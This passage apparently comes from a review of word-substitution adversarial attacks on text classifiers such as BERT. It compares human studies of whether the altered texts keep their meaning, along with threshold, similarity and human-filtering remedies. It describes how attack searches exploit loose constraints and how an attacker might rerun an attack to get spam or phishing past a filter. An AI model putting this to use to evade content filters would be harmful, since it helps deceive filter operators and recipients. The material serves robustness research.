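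But 27 of 30 does not measure the share of bad substitutes in the genetic attack, because WordNet lists so few synonyms per word that even an excellent list of 30 would mostly fail this test. For example, "tart" would count as a failure for "pie". The 2018 attack also filters its neighbours down to four.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to rate individual substitutions. From these ratings and a probabilistic analysis, they estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they studied on BERT did not preserve meaning. This standard is strict for texts with several swaps, because every swap must preserve the meaning. If each swap had a 60% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a text with five swaps would meet the standard only 8% of the time.

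### Whether readers notice the changes

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these reader studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used nine attacks from TextAttack on sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 participants, about half of them through a paid survey platform. The texts came from IMDB, MR and Yelp and had at most 50 words. Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, labelled the sentiment of each and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. This gave roughly 210 answers about altered texts per attack. Participants later saw altered texts beside the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

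| Attack | Source of substitutes | Original label given (%) | Alteration suspected (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, version of Jia and colleagues | counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| Improved genetic algorithm | counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
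| Sememe and swarm | HowNet | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| Unaltered texts | none | 88.8 | 21.4 | not rated |

How well the altered texts keep their meaning is more closely related to the source of the substitute words than to the type of search. The two genetic attacks and the greedy TextFooler all use counter-fitted embeddings, and readers labelled their texts almost as well as unaltered ones. The attack that combines sememes with particle-swarm search preserved meaning much less well, probably because HowNet provides large sets of substitutes.

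However, the study's sampling may exaggerate the problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of modification, up to 40% of the words, whereas the swarm usually changes far fewer. The two genetic attacks had a limit of 20%. The heavier modification can't explain the whole gap, because TextFooler's texts also went up to 40%, and the researchers found no correlation between the number of changes and validity.

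Across all nine attacks, participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and, when told how many words had changed, identified 52.4% of the changed words. Unlike ordinary readers, they knew to look for computer-altered texts, but they suspected only 21.4% of the unaltered ones.

Grammatical errors probably did make readers more suspicious, although Dyrmishi and colleagues report that they did not. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, and they seem to have counted "yes" as a report of errors. With the answers reversed, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered correct. Such a mistake would also explain why reported errors seemed to fall as more words changed, while LanguageTool detected more.

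The attacks did less damage to meaning in longer reviews. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, attacked a RoBERTa classifier (a relative of BERT) on 170 IMDB reviews and collected between three and four sentiment ratings per text. Among the texts that fooled the classifier, 82% of the swarm's and 86% of the genetic attack's kept their sentiment. The researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, which probably raised these figures. The swarm succeeded on every review and the genetic attack on only 38.2%, so the swarm produced far more valid adversarial texts, though it used an average of about 141,000 queries for each.

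### Why the search finds real changes of meaning

The fitness function rewards any increase in the target label's probability, whether the swap exploits a mistake in the victim model or changes the text's meaning. If the constraints allow both kinds of swap, the search does not favor the first.

In one review used by Mozes and colleagues, the writer calls a film one of the "dullest" ever. The swarm attack changed this word to "deepest", and the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive. Calling a film deep is usually praise, so the new word was reasonable evidence of a positive review. But the rest of the review was so hostile that readers still gave it the lowest possible rating, so the altered text counts as valid. In a one-sentence review, the same swap would have changed the correct label.

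Word substitutions are more likely to change the correct label in natural language inference, because a single noun can decide the answer. In an invented example, the premise is "A chef is frying fish in a restaurant kitchen", the hypothesis is "A chef is cooking seafood", and the attack tries to change the label from entailment to contradiction. Suppose the substitutes for "seafood" include "fish" and "shellfish". A good classifier might give contradiction a probability of 2% with "fish" and 70% with "shellfish". The search picks "shellfish" because the classifier correctly distinguishes the two words, and the experimenter records a successful attack.

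As classifiers improve, invalid swaps make up a larger share of the swaps that change their answers. Suppose one permitted swap in ten is invalid because it changes the correct label, and the classifier follows 90% of these changes. If it also wrongly changes its answer for 5% of the harmless swaps, two-thirds of the swaps that change its answer are invalid. If it does so for only 1%, the share rises to 91%.

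A stronger search exploits loose constraints more fully. If no valid alteration of a text fools the model but the constraints permit an invalid one that does, a perfect search will always find the invalid one, and the attack will count as a success. A weaker search may miss it, so improving the search on such texts only adds false successes.

The IMDB experiment gives some evidence that altered texts that fool the classifier are more likely to have changed in meaning. Of the genetic attack's texts that failed to fool the classifier, 98% kept their sentiment, compared with 86% of those that succeeded. More swaps can't explain the difference, because among texts that kept their sentiment, the failed ones had 14.0% of their words changed and the successful ones 6.9%. Some of the difference may come from lukewarm reviews, which are easier to attack and to misread.

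People also often changed a review's sentiment when they swapped words by hand. The 43 participants could see the classifier's output and were told to preserve the meaning. They fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews, but only 58% of those altered reviews kept their sentiment.

There is less evidence that a stronger search itself lowers validity, and it may also help preserve validity by finding a solution with fewer changes. Zang and colleagues did show that validity fell when they loosened the genetic attack's limits.

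### Tighter thresholds

One remedy is to use human judgment to set the automatic constraints. Morris and colleagues asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words. They give the 2018 attack's limit as 0.75, apparently because they read its distance of 0.5 as a squared distance. They then had people rate texts made at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98 as the minimum. They also required that LanguageTool find no new errors in the altered text.

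With these constraints, the ratings for TextFooler's texts rose to about 4, but the success rate of its greedy search fell by between 71 and 88 points on five datasets. It dropped from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues also tested the genetic search on MR, where replacing TextFooler's constraints with the stricter ones cut its success rate from 95.0% to 12.0% and the greedy search's from 91.1% to 10.6%. Under the stricter constraints, the genetic search's texts scored 4.11 for meaning and the greedy search's 4.06, so the genetic search's slightly higher success rate did not come with a lower meaning score.

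The word threshold had the largest effect on TextFooler's success rate on MR. Removing it while keeping the other two constraints raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

Some of the lost successes were probably valid. In the two later reader studies, 86% and 93% of TextFooler's texts kept their original label. If about 86% of its successes on MR did too, then before the thresholds changed it had produced valid adversarial texts for roughly three-quarters of the snippets. The strict rules therefore remove many texts that change the meaning slightly but not the correct label. Because these rules leave a small search space, a low success rate under them is weak evidence that a classifier is robust to substitutions outside that space.

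Strict thresholds also allow words that are not good synonyms. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word it was 0.43, meaning these forms tend to be closer to the original than its synonyms are. A higher threshold therefore favors swaps like "film" to "films", which was enough to change BERT's output in one of Morris and colleagues' examples. Many such swaps are ungrammatical, and LanguageTool often fails to flag them.

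### Similarity in the fitness function

Another remedy is to include similarity in the search objective, as the hard-label genetic attack does. This can only work as well as the similarity measure. That attack uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, and Chiang and Lee found that the encoder's similarity score barely depends on the kind of replacement word. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when up to ten words were replaced with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum at 0.85 or lower.

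A search can also exploit the sentence similarity measure directly. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on the constraints. Chiang and Lee summarise these attacks as inserting antonyms while keeping the sentence similarity as high as possible.

This affects the hard-label attack less than it might seem. Much of the attack's gain in similarity comes from restoring original words, which safely recovers the meaning. When it has to choose between substitutes, they come from counter-fitted embeddings, which contained no antonyms in Chiang and Lee's sample. The encoder would be less reliable with substitutes from BERT, which do include antonyms. But if a substitute set is full of synonyms in the wrong sense, the encoder can't filter them out, because it scores them about as highly as the right ones.

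Better substitutes would address the cause more directly. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses large language models in a two-step attack that ranks words by importance and then replaces them. People and GPT-4 rated the resulting texts much higher than those from earlier attacks. A genetic or swarm search could also use such substitutes, though it would still favor whichever changed the meaning most.

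### Human filtering

People can also remove bad texts after the attack. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, filtered texts this way to build a benchmark from 14 kinds of attack, including the sememe and swarm attack. They first kept only texts that fooled all three victim models. For word substitutions, they also discarded texts with more than 15% of the words changed. Five trained workers then labelled each remaining text, and the text stayed in the benchmark if at least four agreed on the original label.

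The swarm attack's success rate fell from 89.1% to 8.3% on SST-2 and from 78.5% to 3.5% on MNLI, another inference dataset. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support the claim in its abstract that around 90% of the adversarial texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The automatic steps removed 60% to 80% of the texts, mostly for reasons that have little to do with meaning, such as failing to fool a second model. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% were rejected because the annotators didn't agree enough and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so between a third and a half were acceptable.

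Filtering shows that the attacks find real errors. The benchmark's test set contains 496 sememe and swarm texts that passed every check. On these, ALBERT and DeBERTa, two of the strongest classifiers in the study, averaged 70.4% and 65.3% accuracy across the tasks, compared with about 92% for both on the ordinary benchmark. Neither model was used to create the texts. Filtering requires five readings per text, which is practical for a fixed test set but not for attacking each new model or for adversarial training on thousands of texts.

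### Attacks that only have to pass a filter

Researchers also disagree about whether an adversarial text has to look natural. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, accepts invalid words and broken syntax only when the purpose is to make a model more robust, since people and grammar checkers can easily spot them. Morris and colleagues argue that the right constraints depend on the attacker's situation. For example, people who download a pirated document know someone altered it to get it past a filter, and don't mind as long as they can read it.

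Dyrmishi and colleagues object that spam, phishing and false news still have to influence a reader after they pass the filter. An abusive comment fails if it no longer reads as abusive, and awkward wording can reveal that an email is phishing. They allow an exception for systems that don't involve or affect people.

This objection is stronger for validity than for naturalness. A spammer needs the offer to remain understandable, but many genuine messages are clumsy too, and a mass mailing can succeed even if most recipients distrust it. The attacker can also read the altered message before sending it and run the search again if it makes no sense. At a validity of 63.5%, someone with one message to send may need a second or third attempt.

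If a developer uses the same attack to measure a classifier's robustness and nobody reads the altered texts, every text whose meaning has changed counts as an error, even though the classifier may have labeled it correctly.
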